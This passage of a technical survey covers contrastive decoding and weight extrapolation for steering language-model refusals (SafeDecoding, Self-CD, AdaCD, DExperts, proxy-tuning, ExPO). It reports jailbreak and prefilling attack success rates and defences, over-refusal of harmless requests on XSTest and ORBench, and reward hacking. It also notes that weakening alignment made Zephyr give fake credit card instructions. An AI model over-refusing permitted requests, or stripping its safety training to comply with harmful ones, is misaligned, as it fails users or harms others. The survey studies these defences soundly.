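The expert alone blocked most attacks but also refused harmless requests, which sharply lowered its MT-Bench score. SafeDecoding kept almost all of the original model's quality. The shared list is probably part of the reason, because an answer can begin with a refusal only if the original model also ranks that opening fairly high. The method added 3% to 7% to the time per token. It was less effective on Dolphin, a model without safety training, where the DeepInception attack still succeeded every time.

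Borderline requests are a harder test than MT-Bench because the original model already assigns some probability to refusing them. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, Wang and colleagues found that SafeDecoding raised Llama-2-7b-chat's false refusals from 20.0% to 28.4%, as judged by a language model. When they counted refusal phrases instead, the rate rose from 26.8% to 65.6%.

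Another drawback of steering only the opening is that the model can refuse a harmful request and then comply, as it did in 31 of 250 responses. Xu and colleagues measured attack success by looking for refusal phrases, so such a reply would count as a successful defence. This may explain why, on Guanaco, the success rate of the DeepInception attack fell from 100% to 2% while GPT-4's average harm rating fell only from 4.34 to 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5.

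SafeDecoding also did not protect Llama-2-7b-chat against prefilling. When attackers supplied the first ten tokens of the answer, they succeeded 34% of the time with SafeDecoding and 33% without it. Wang and colleagues reduced the rate to 3.6% by training a small expert to return to a refusal after a harmful opening and applying its predictions throughout the answer. False refusals on XSTest rose only to 20.8%, but on Llama-2-13b-chat the method lowered the score on school mathematics problems from 32.3 to 26.5.

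### Subtracting refusals with Self-CD

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, worked on the opposite problem, models that are too cautious. They asked two models to classify questions as safe or unsafe and measured how much words such as "kill" influenced the decision. These words had a similar influence in harmless and harmful questions, and a greater influence when a system prompt stressed safety. They therefore treated the prompt's effect as a sample of the model's excessive caution and subtracted it.

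Their method, Self-CD (self-contrastive decoding), computes

safety-prompted logits − 2.5 × (safety-prompted logits − plain logits)

A coefficient of 1 would restore the plain output. The remaining 1.5 moves the model beyond it, so in the general rule α = 1.5 and the plain output is the positive side.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models on the harmless part of XSTest and on OKTest, their own set of 300 harmless questions that contain sensitive words. The table gives the percentage of questions refused, averaged over the eight models.

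| Test | Safety prompt | No system prompt | Self-CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmless | 37.2 | 21.1 | 4.8 |
| OKTest | 28.2 | 14.4 | 6.6 |

The paper's abstract reports an average reduction of 20%, which is best read as at least 20 percentage points. Removing the safety prompt accounts for about half of the reduction on XSTest and nearly two thirds on OKTest. The contrast itself contributes about 16 points on XSTest and 8 on OKTest.

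Shi and colleagues also used one of the test sets, XSTest, to choose the strength α. Llama-2-7b-chat refused 38.0% of the harmless questions in XSTest at α = 0, 19.2% at α = 1, 10.0% at α = 1.5 and 17.2% at α = 2. They chose the best value and reported results on the same questions, so the XSTest figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

They also claimed that Self-CD has almost no effect on safety, based on comparing answers with and without it on two sets of hazardous questions, including the harmful part of XSTest. Each version won about equally often. These win rates do not measure how many harmful requests each version refused.

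### Switching between the two with AdaCD

SafeDecoding always pushes towards refusal, even when the request is harmless, while Self-CD always pushes away from it, even when the request is dangerous. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, April 2026) introduced AdaCD (adaptive contrastive decoding), which chooses the direction separately at each of the first ten tokens.

The paper's main example is the question "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", which is about a video game. Qwen3-8B refuses it. The most likely first token is "I" at 60.8%, as in "I'm sorry", but "Kill" has 0.87% and "Sure" has 0.41%. A helpful answer is therefore available if the program can tell when to favour it. For each token, AdaCD works as follows:

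1. It runs the model on the request alone, and again with the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!"
2. It subtracts the plain logits from the refusing prompt's logits and applies softmax. The result, ΔP, is a set of probabilities that sum to 1. Tokens that the refusing prompt raises most, relative to the plain output, have the largest shares.
3. It takes the refusing prompt's top token and finds its rank in the plain output. The agreement ratio is 1 divided by this rank.
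4. It compares the highest probability in each output. The plain output passes this confidence test if its highest probability is at least 0.9 times the refusing prompt's.
5. If the agreement ratio is also at least 0.9, the program adds 4.5 × ΔP. Otherwise, it subtracts 4.5 × ΔP. It then picks the token with the highest score.

The agreement ratio can only be 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, so a threshold of 0.9 requires both outputs to have the same top token.

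In the following illustration, a model is inclined to refuse a harmless request but is not certain.

| First token | Plain output | Refusing prompt | ΔP | Score after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 60% | 96% | 88.9% | −3.04 |
| Sure | 30% | 3% | 5.6% | −0.22 |
| The | 10% | 1% | 5.6% | −0.24 |

"Sorry" is the top token in both outputs, so the agreement test passes. The confidence test fails because 60% is less than 0.9 × 96%, or 86.4%. The program subtracts ΔP, so "Sure" becomes the top token. If the plain output had given "Sorry" 90%, the program would have added ΔP and the model would have refused.

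#### Which output the formula starts from

The scores in the illustration, the paper's final formula and its pseudocode all start from the refusing prompt's probabilities. This is surprising for a method meant to reduce refusals. The caption of one table instead describes subtraction from the "original distribution".

The starting point often doesn't affect whether the model refuses, because 4.5 × ΔP can outweigh any gap between two probabilities. It has more effect on which helpful opening is chosen, because these openings all have small shares of ΔP. In the illustration, starting from the plain output would also select "Sure", but with a lead over "The" of 0.20 instead of 0.02.

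#### Results

Qi and colleagues tested AdaCD on three models with 8 or 9 billion weights and reran Self-CD for comparison. They also tried a version of AdaCD that always subtracts. The table shows the percentage of requests refused, averaged over three sets of harmless requests and three sets of malicious ones.

| Model and requests | No contrast | Self-CD | AdaCD, always subtracting | AdaCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
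| Llama 3, harmless | 32.6 | 19.9 | 10.0 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3, malicious | 99.3 | 91.5 | 95.4 | 99.1 |
| Gemma 2, harmless | 41.2 | 36.5 | 28.1 | 33.0 |
| Gemma 2, malicious | 99.7 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3, harmless | 14.8 | 8.7 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3, malicious | 99.4 | 93.4 | 98.7 | 99.7 |

AdaCD reduced refusals of harmless requests by 10.4 points on average and left refusals of malicious ones almost unchanged. It outperformed Self-CD on harmless requests by at most 3.5 points, so its main improvement over Self-CD was in safety. With Self-CD, the share of malicious requests that Llama 3 did not refuse rose from 0.7% to 8.5%.

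These results also show why Shi and colleagues found so little harm. They had used the malicious part of XSTest, where Self-CD lowered refusals by only 0.5 to 2 points. Refusals fell by 5 to 7 points on AdvBench and 10 to 14 on JailBench, so their finding did not generalise to those two test sets.

The switch explains only part of AdaCD's lead over Self-CD. AdaCD refused fewer harmless requests and more malicious ones than Self-CD on every model, even when it always subtracted. The extreme prompt may have helped. On Qwen3, replacing it with a prompt that put safety above helpfulness raised refusals of harmless requests from 7.9% to 9.6% and slightly lowered refusals of malicious ones.

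AdaCD also has a plausibility cutoff, which Self-CD lacks. It keeps tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability in the plain output. This is looser than the usual 10% because helpful openings can be rare. In the video game example, a 10% limit would remove "Kill". Without a cutoff, the model often produced nonsense. One answer about killing time at an airport was "Airort delays K", and the measured refusal rate for Llama 3 on harmless XSTest questions rose from 1.6% to 56.8%. Garbled text might also explain why refusals under Self-CD rose again at α = 2.

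AdaCD limits the contrast to ten tokens, and extending it to the whole answer lowered refusals of harmless requests by only a further 0.4 points on Llama 3, 0.6 on Gemma 2 and 1.0 on Qwen3. AdaCD took 2% to 5% more time per token than ordinary generation, whereas Self-CD took about twice as long. GPT-4 rated AdaCD's ordinary answers 4.49 out of 5, slightly above the unmodified model's 4.43, and rated Self-CD's 3.88.

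#### What the switch detects

Qi and colleagues explain the switch mainly by whether the model's outputs with and without the prompt agree. The model would refuse a malicious request either way, so the two outputs match, but they should differ on a harmless request. In the speculative method of Wang and colleagues, a mismatch instead suggests danger, because the expert answers harmless requests normally.

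The confidence test plays a larger role in the experiments than this explanation suggests. The table shows refusals on ORBench, the harmless prompt set that the models refused most often.

| Model | No contrast | Agreement test only | Confidence test only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 67.2% | 65.0% | 36.2% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 74.9% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3 | 30.6% | 28.8% | 20.7% | 16.7% |

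The agreement test alone achieved almost nothing, probably because a model about to refuse a harmless request often begins with the same token as one told to refuse everything. The confidence test can still catch these cases if the model is less confident in the refusal, so AdaCD depends on the model refusing malicious requests more confidently than harmless ones. Lu and colleagues' findings cast some doubt on this, because the models they studied treated the two kinds of request as similar.

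The malicious requests in these tests were easy to recognise, since each model refused at least 98.8% of every malicious set even without contrast. A successful jailbreak, however, makes "Sure" the top token in the plain output. The agreement test would then fail, and AdaCD would subtract the refusal direction, pushing the model further towards compliance. Qi and colleagues did not test the kinds of attack that SafeDecoding was designed to stop.

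They also tuned the settings on the benchmarks they report. They compared different strengths and thresholds on Llama 3, and varied the cutoff and the number of steered tokens on all three models. The same settings worked on Gemma 2 and Qwen3, which is encouraging, but new requests would be a better test.

Qi and colleagues turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. With it on, the first ten tokens would belong to the reasoning, and the decision to refuse might come much later. *ShallowDefend*, for example, trains a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer, and the effect of that training is spread across the assessment and peaks near the decision. In such a model, a contrast limited to the opening tokens could end before the decision is made.

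## Contrasting two models with different weights

SafeDecoding amplifies the difference between a chatbot and a copy of it fine-tuned to refuse. The difference can also come from two other models. DExperts, the 2021 method of Liu, Sap and colleagues, uses three models: a base model that writes the text, an expert fine-tuned on harmless writing, and an anti-expert fine-tuned on toxic writing. The rule is

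new logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each token's base probability by (expert probability ÷ anti-expert probability)^α and rescales the results to sum to 1. The base model supplies most of the knowledge and fluency, so the expert and anti-expert can be much smaller.

The anti-expert can affect a sentence before any offensive word appears. One of the paper's examples begins "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Neither "her" nor "his" is toxic as the next word, but the anti-expert gives "her" more probability because it leads towards violence. The subtraction then makes that continuation less likely.

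### Making GPT-2 less toxic

Liu, Sap and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the labellers had called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no labeller had called toxic. The base model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, and α was 2. Before adding the difference, they applied a plausibility cutoff that kept only the base model's most likely tokens, enough to cover 90% of the probability.

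The test used 25 short continuations of each of 10,000 harmless openings, scored with Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic. Lower perplexity means more fluent text. The last column is the number of different three-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

| Method | At least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Variety |
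|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Base model and anti-expert, no expert | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, 124 million weights each | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, 355 million | 12.5% | 32.5 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, 774 million | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

Fine-tuning on clean comments alone achieved little, so most of the improvement came from the subtraction. The version without an expert uses the base model as the positive side of the general rule. It was more toxic than full DExperts and much less fluent, probably because GPT-2 learned from web pages and the anti-expert from online comments. The difference between the two models therefore includes everything that distinguishes a comment from a web page. An expert trained on comments from the same source cancels most of that difference, much as ROSE's nonsense prompt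 cancelled the incidental effects of having a system prompt.

A second experiment, on positive and negative sentiment, also showed the need for a matched pair. The hardest openings were ones that GPT-2 had continued negatively all 25 times. On these, subtracting a negative anti-expert from the base model at a strength of 2.0 made only 4.4% of continuations positive, while using both an expert and an anti-expert at a strength of 3.2 made 36.4% positive. The difference in strength may explain some of the gap. The positive expert alone reached 43.8%, but it was trained on film reviews and tended to turn every text towards films.

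The reduction in toxicity was smaller in human ratings than in the classifier's scores. Raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 more often than the reverse, by 10 percentage points, and found the two about equally fluent. They compared randomly chosen continuations, most of which would have been harmless anyway, whereas the classifier-based measure uses the most toxic of 25. Liu, Sap and colleagues also warn that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority groups, so the measured improvement could partly reflect fewer mentions of those groups.

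#### Smaller experts and less data

The smallest experts reduced toxicity as much as the largest, but their output was somewhat less fluent. On the hard sentiment openings, larger experts helped a little, raising the share of positive continuations from 31.6% with the smallest to 36.4% with the largest. The smallest pair doubled the time per continuation, and the largest more than tripled it.

Three minutes of fine-tuning on about 650 toxic comments, less than 0.4% of the full set, was enough to reduce toxicity to about the level of the best earlier method. More data reduced it further.

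The method does not need access to the base model's weights. For GPT-3 Ada, OpenAI's service returned the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and applying the method to those tokens reduced the rate of toxic output from 51.5% to 11.1%.

### Proxy-tuning

If the expert and anti-expert can be small, a developer could fine-tune a small model and transfer the effect to a large one. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, call this proxy-tuning. The expert is a small tuned model, the anti-expert is the same model before tuning, and the rule is the DExperts formula with α = 1:

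new logits = large base logits + (small tuned logits − small untuned logits)

They took the difference between the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 with and without chat training, and added it to the untuned 13- and 70-billion-weight versions. The table shows the results for the larger model, in percent. Higher is better except for toxicity.

| Test | 7B chat model | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat model |
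|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School mathematics | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Liu, Han and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 91.1% of the gap between the base and chat models at 13 billion weights and 88.1% at 70 billion, averaged over the five tests. Results at 70 billion varied widely between tests: proxy-tuning closed 53% of the gap in mathematics and 121% on written answers to TruthfulQA, where it beat the chat model.

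The share of the gap closed also overstates how well the method works, because the small chat model is already good at most of these tasks. Using that model alone would close about 87% of the gap at 13 billion weights and 76% at 70 billion. The large model's contribution is the improvement over the small chat model. At 70 billion weights, this was 9 points in mathematics and 3 to 6 points on the other tests where improvement was possible.

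#### When the large model does not help

Rearranging the formula makes that contribution easier to see:

new logits = small tuned logits + (large base logits − small untuned logits)

The bracketed term contrasts a large model with a small one, as Li and colleagues did. Proxy-tuning helps only if the large model's extra knowledge is useful for the task.

On programming problems, steering a larger base model with a small code-trained model was mostly no better than using the small model alone. On one benchmark, a 7-billion-weight model trained on code had a 68.9% chance of solving a problem within ten attempts. Steering the 13-billion-weight base model with it gave 65.7%, and steering the 70-billion-weight one gave 70.7%. A 70-billion-weight model trained directly on code reached 89.2%. On a second benchmark, both steered models did worse than the small model. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest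 that more general pretraining adds little once a model has specialised.

*Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* reports that the combination can even be worse than either model alone when the two learned very different things in pretraining. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) includes the large model's logits while training the small one, and warns that giving them too much weight makes the small model learn the large model's errors.

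#### What the difference contains

The affected tokens suggest that chat training changes style and reasoning more than factual knowledge. On TruthfulQA, the words that gained the most probability included "Here", "Additionally" and "common", which often appeared in the phrase "is a common myth". In mathematical solutions, proxy-tuning raised the chosen tokens' probability by an average of 13.1 percentage points on the left side of equations, which sets out the calculation, and 5.6 points on the right side, which gives the result.

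In a version with an adjustable α, answers to TruthfulQA became more truthful as α rose from 0.2 to 2, but they were most informative at 0.4. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that stronger tuning makes the model decline to answer more often, so a higher truthfulness score may partly reflect fewer attempts.

#### The shared vocabulary

The three models can come from different families but, as in any contrast between models, they must use the same vocabulary.

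*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by converting each model's predictions into predictions of the next byte, a unit of stored text that is usually one letter in English. The paper combined Llama-3.1-8B with the difference between tuned and untuned versions of OLMo2-1B, a model from another developer. The combination consistently beat both the Llama base model and the tuned OLMo2-1B.

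Limited access to token probabilities is a further obstacle. OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 returned only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partial answer, so Liu, Han and colleagues tested their method on that model only with multiple-choice questions about recent news. Accuracy rose only from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though they had trained the expert on articles retrieved for those same questions.

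### Why the log-ratio acts as a reward

Proxy-tuning treats the difference between a tuned and an untuned model as something that can be scaled and applied to another model. A result from reinforcement learning explains why this is reasonable. In one common form of preference training, a reward model learns to score answers, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. A language model trained only for a high score can exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. Developers therefore penalize the language model for moving away from the reference model, which is the language model before this training.

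Let x be the request, y an answer, r(x, y) its reward, and π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) the probabilities that the trained and reference models give it. Training tries to maximise the average, over answers the trained model writes, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x))

The number β sets the size of the penalty. The average log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical.

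The best possible model has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the training objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Training cannot change the first term, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*.

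In the reward equation, the contrast between the trained model and its reference, measured as their log-ratio multiplied by β, equals the reward minus a term that depends only on the request. That term cancels when we compare two answers to the same request, so the log-ratio ranks them exactly as the reward does, which is why researchers call it the implicit reward.

#### Amplification as a weaker penalty

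Now take the trained model as the positive side and the reference as the negative side. Under the whole-text rule,

π* × (π* ÷ π_ref)^α ∝ π_ref × e^((1 + α) r/β)

This is the model that training would have produced with a penalty of β/(1 + α). Suppose a reference model refuses a request 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 higher for refusing than for complying. Training with β = 1 raises refusals to 40%, and amplifying the result at α = 1 raises them to 65%, the same as training with β = ½.

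Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derived this result and used it to try out penalties without retraining. Their λ equals 1 + α, so values between 0 and 1 weaken the training and values above 1 strengthen it. They asked versions of the chat model Zephyr-7B how to make a fake credit card:

| λ | α | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | gives instructions |
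| 1/6 | −5/6 | says it does not condone crime, then offers an overview |
| 1 | 0 | advises strongly against it |
| 10 | 9 | warns against it, with words run together and misspelt |

The derivation describes whole texts, but their program applies the contrast token by token, so it only approximates training with a weaker penalty. Real training also stops short of the ideal model π*. Even so, they report that contrasted models behaved very similarly to models retrained with the corresponding penalty in summarisation, dialogue and a task on reducing hallucinations. They recommend using the contrast to find a good penalty and then retraining once, because running two models doubles the time and memory for every answer. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) investigates how to get the same adjustable strength from a single model.

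As usual, a weaker penalty can also increase the effect of flaws in the reward model. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores for no good reason, the log-ratio contains that bias, and amplifying it makes answers even longer.

#### Using one model's reward on another

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, use the equation in reverse to derive a reward from a tuned model. They define the reward as the log-ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to its reference's, which makes the tuned model optimal for that reward with β = 1. This works for any tuned model, even if nobody used a reward in training. But because it holds by definition, it can't show that the implicit reward is what the developers wanted.

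Proxy-tuning, which Mitchell and colleagues arrived at separately, can be explained as taking the reward from a small tuned model and its base version, and using the large base model as the reference. In their illustration, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model predicts a place but doesn't single out the right one. The small base model also gives some probability to his year of birth, so the ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the base model's is higher for places than for years. Multiplying the large base model's probabilities by this ratio makes the correct city the most likely answer.

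The combination was tested on three model families, with GPT-4 as the judge. Steering a large base model with a small pair closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large one. Taking the tuning difference from the larger model instead mostly improved helpfulness, so a small pair may transfer less of the helpfulness that direct training would give. Generation was almost 2.5 times as fast when the small tuned model drafted tokens for the combination to check.

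### Penalising tokens that the base model favours

A safety-trained model and its base model are a natural pair to contrast. The difference between them matters most after the first few tokens of an answer, where safety training was weakest. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) attributed this to the training signal being weaker there and tried to compensate for it during generation.

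At every token, their program runs both models and finds the tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained one. It then subtracts a penalty from each of these tokens' logits:

penalty = α × (base logit − safety-trained logit)

This matches the general rule for the penalised tokens, with the safety-trained model as the positive side. All other tokens keep their original logits and gain probability only through rescaling. In the earlier example, if the cautious output came from a safety-trained model and the plain one from its base, only "Sure" would receive a penalty. With log-probabilities and α = 1, "Sorry" would rise from 40% to 49%, compared with 79.5% under the full rule.

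The one-sided version is gentler, and it avoids boosting stray tokens with enormous quotients because it never raises a token's logit. But adding a constant to all of one model's logits, which has no effect under the full rule, changes the penalty for some tokens and not for others under this version, so raw logits and log-probabilities can give different results.

#### Results

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the defence reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks from 47.5% to 0.2%. It stays active throughout the answer, unlike SafeDecoding, which failed against such attacks.

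The paper describes the effect on ordinary ability as minimal, and scores on seven of nine benchmarks changed by less than a point. MMLU fell from 68.0 to 66.8, and ToxiGen, which tests the handling of hateful statements, fell from 53.3 to 48.6, a notable loss for a safety method. None of the nine benchmarks measures over-refusal, so it's hard to tell how much of the protection comes from recognizing dangerous requests and how much from a general tendency to refuse.

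The defence may have a broad effect. On harmful requests, the safety-trained model's KL divergence from its base was about 1.8 at the start of an answer and 0.5 later. With the defence, it was 10 at the start and 6 later. A KL divergence of 10 is an average log-ratio of 10, which means the defended model typically gives its tokens about 22,000 times the probability that the base model does. The method was meant to extend protection to later tokens, but it also moves the start of the answer much further from the base model than safety training did.

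The 0.2% also comes from a mild version of the attack, which Bach and colleagues chose to demonstrate the mechanism. A stronger version succeeded 90.1% of the time against the same unprotected model. The rate fell to 14.8% against a model trained to suppress the tokens its base favours, which runs without a second model.

### Choosing the two models

The best size gap between the two models depends on what the smaller one is for. In Li and colleagues' original method, the small model supplies faults to subtract, so a wider gap produced better text until the small model became too crude. In proxy-tuning, a pair of small models supplies the wanted behaviour, and the pair's skill limits the result. Similarly, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) used a contrast between weak models to produce training data for a stronger one, and reported larger gains when the weak and strong models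 were closer in ability.

A single weak model can reveal only the faults it shows more strongly than the large model does. Su and Xu give an example in which contrastive decoding kept repeating "The Pentagon" and "The drones would likely", even though it is supposed to discourage repetition. Its text was also less varied than text from ordinary random sampling on all three of their test sets.

Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela (2025), in *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation*, subtract the predictions of several weak models, each chosen for a different fault. One might be a small model that repeats itself, and another might be trained on informal or biased text. The method either averages the weak models' predictions or penalises a token only when most of them agree. They report more fluent, coherent and varied text than with one weak model.

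Averaging the log-probabilities of four models makes a fault that only one of them shows count a quarter as much as it would if that model were subtracted alone. A majority rule would ignore the fault altogether. If each model is chosen for a different fault, subtracting each with its own strength might work better. Every additional model also adds to the computation needed for each token.

The hardest part of contrasting two models is controlling for their other differences. Chat training changes formatting, tone and the tendency to decline as well as safety, so the contrast includes all of these. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens their base model favoured were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were explicitly harmful. They interpret this as a sign that safety training changes style as well as content. It also means that much of the defence's effect is on style.

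Some of those differences may have nothing to do with safety training. For this analysis, Bach and colleagues describe comparing the base model Llama-3.1-8B with the tuned model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is from an earlier release, so the comparison would also include whatever Meta changed between releases.

As a remedy, DExperts suggests fine-tuning both models from the same checkpoint on texts that differ only in the property to be steered. This takes more work than downloading a chat model and its base. It also requires examples of the unwanted behaviour and creates an anti-expert, a model trained to produce that behaviour. As Liu, Sap and colleagues acknowledge, someone could use the same technique to generate hateful text.

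## Adding and subtracting the weights themselves

Proxy-tuning runs three models for every token. If the models share an architecture, a developer can instead subtract one set of weights from another before generation starts, add the difference to the weights of the model being steered, and run only that model.

### Task vectors

Let θ stand for the full list of a model's weights. Fine-tuning changes most of them slightly, and the list of changes is a task vector:

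τ = θ_tuned − θ_original

A developer can add a multiple of τ to a model to give it the trained behaviour, or subtract a multiple to move it away from that behaviour. Adding several task vectors to the same model combines their effects.

Task vectors date from 2022, and one of their first uses was to make GPT-2 less toxic. Researchers fine-tuned the model on toxic text and subtracted the resulting change in weights, the task vector, from the original weights. The edited model wrote less toxic text with little loss of fluency. The method resembles using DExperts with only its anti-expert, the model trained on toxic text.

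Combining vectors works best when they don't interfere with each other. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, a study of models that process images and text, attributes the success of such sums to pretraining. It found that different directions in the weights come to control separate parts of what the model does.

### From weights to logits

For a given text, let z(θ) be the logit of one token. Its gradient, ∇z, lists how fast the logit changes as each weight changes. For a small change Δ in the weights,

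z(θ + Δ) ≈ z(θ) + ∇z(θ) · Δ

The dot means multiplying each weight's change by its entry in the gradient and adding up the results. Doubling a small Δ therefore roughly doubles the change in the logit.

Now let θ₀ be the original weights and θ₁ = θ₀ + Δ the tuned ones. Continuing past the tuned model by αΔ gives

z(θ₁ + αΔ) ≈ z(θ₀) + (1 + α) ∇z(θ₀) · Δ ≈ z(θ₁) + α (z(θ₁) − z(θ₀))

The last expression is the general rule, with the tuned model as the positive side and the original as the negative side, so extrapolating the weights approximates extrapolating the logits for every token and every text at once.

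The approximation ignores curvature, the change in the gradient as the weights move. To second order, if curvature contributes b to a logit at θ₁, it contributes (1 + α)²b after the extrapolation. The general rule would make that contribution (1 + α)b, so the two results differ by α(1 + α)b. Suppose fine-tuning raises the logit of "Sorry" by 1.1, of which 0.1 comes from curvature. At α = 1, the general rule raises the logit by 2.2 and the extrapolated weights raise it by 2.4. At α = 4, the general rule raises it by 5.5 and the extrapolated weights raise it by 7.5.

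*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) tests the first-order formula by changing the weights of a single layer in the direction that raises a chosen logit fastest. The effect matched the prediction closely up to a step size of 0.01 but diverged from it at very large steps. This is only a partial test, because fine-tuning usually changes many layers together. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies whole fine-tuning runs and shows that a linear approximation predicts the tuned model's performance when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original weights.

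An inaccurate direction can also worsen the result. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) takes two checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run and extrapolates to weights the run has not yet reached. Moderate extrapolation improved scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, but going further lowered them. According to the paper, this is because two checkpoints give only a rough estimate of the direction, and extrapolation multiplies the error.

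#### What a developer gains and loses

The altered model needs only one pass per token and no second model in memory. But the developer can't adjust the strength for individual requests, because a new strength requires a new set of weights. SafeDecoding and AdaCD limit their contrast to the first few tokens of an answer, which a permanent change to the weights can't do. Generation also has no separate positive side whose probabilities could be used for a plausibility cutoff.

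*Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead adjusts the logits and leaves the weights unchanged. The method estimates how a training step would shift the logits and adds that shift during generation.

### Continuing past preference training

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, applied weight extrapolation to preference training. Their method, ExPO, starts with a checkpoint from just before this training, θ₀, and one from just after it, θ₁. The new weights are

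θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

Averaging two such checkpoints usually gives a model whose quality lies between theirs. Zheng and colleagues reasoned that θ₁ might lie between θ₀ and a better model. If quality is still rising at θ₁ in the direction of training, a small further step should raise it again. Quality could plausibly still be rising there because preference training often penalises distance from the reference model, and so stops before reaching the highest reward. By the first-order link, ExPO, like amplifying the log-ratio, should act roughly like training with a weaker penalty.

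They tested twelve models with 1.8 to 70 billion weights, choosing α between 0.1 and 0.5 with a reward model that had not been used to train them. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses an AI judge to estimate how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's. A length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The table shows five of the twelve models before and after extrapolation.

| Model | Win rate, % | Length-controlled win rate, % | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
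|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 10.2 → 11.1 | 13.2 → 14.0 | 7.02 → 7.06 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained by Salesforce | 29.2 → 32.7 | 36.0 → 37.8 | 8.08 → 8.45 |
| InternLM2-7B | 20.5 → 28.1 | 18.3 → 22.7 | 7.14 → 7.80 |
| InternLM2-20B | 36.1 → 46.2 | 24.9 → 27.2 | 8.13 → 8.26 |
| Tulu-2-70B | 15.4 → 23.0 | 21.2 → 25.7 | 7.79 → 8.03 |

All twelve models improved on all three measures. Win rates rose by 4.4 points on average, but by only 2.1 after controlling for answer length, so roughly half of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. Scores on six tests of general ability rose slightly overall. Zheng and colleagues did not measure refusals, so the results don't show whether ExPO also strengthens safety training.

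#### Going too far

The ExPO paper studies how the amount of training data affects the method by training versions of Zephyr on different shares of the same preference data and extrapolating each one.

| Share of preference data | Length-controlled win rate, % | With ExPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 20.2 |

ExPO applied to a model trained on 20% of the data beat ordinary training on all of it. The gain was much smaller at 40%, where even a small α made answers far longer without a lasting improvement in reward. In the preference data, the better answers averaged 319 tokens and the worse ones 277. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the 40% model had learned to favour longer answers and that extrapolation amplified this preference. This doesn't explain why the fully trained model gained more than the 40%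 one. Training for longer or with larger steps also made answers longer at small α and lowered the best reward ExPO could reach.

The choice of checkpoints had a larger effect than the amount of data. Extrapolating from a base model through its instruction-tuned version made the answers worse, perhaps because instruction tuning does not directly optimize for human preference. Combining two instruction-tuned models with different base models produced a model that broke down completely. Extrapolating between successive releases of the same chat model also brought no improvement. ExPO, unlike a contrast between outputs, seems to need a second checkpoint trained directly from the first.

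### Subtracting opposite styles

A one-sided difference, such as the one in ExPO, subtracts the original model from the tuned one and so contains everything that training changed. A two-sided difference subtracts a model tuned for the opposite behaviour. Let s be the wanted change in the weights and c the change that both training runs share. In the ideal case,

(θ₀ + c + s) − (θ₀ + c − s) = 2s

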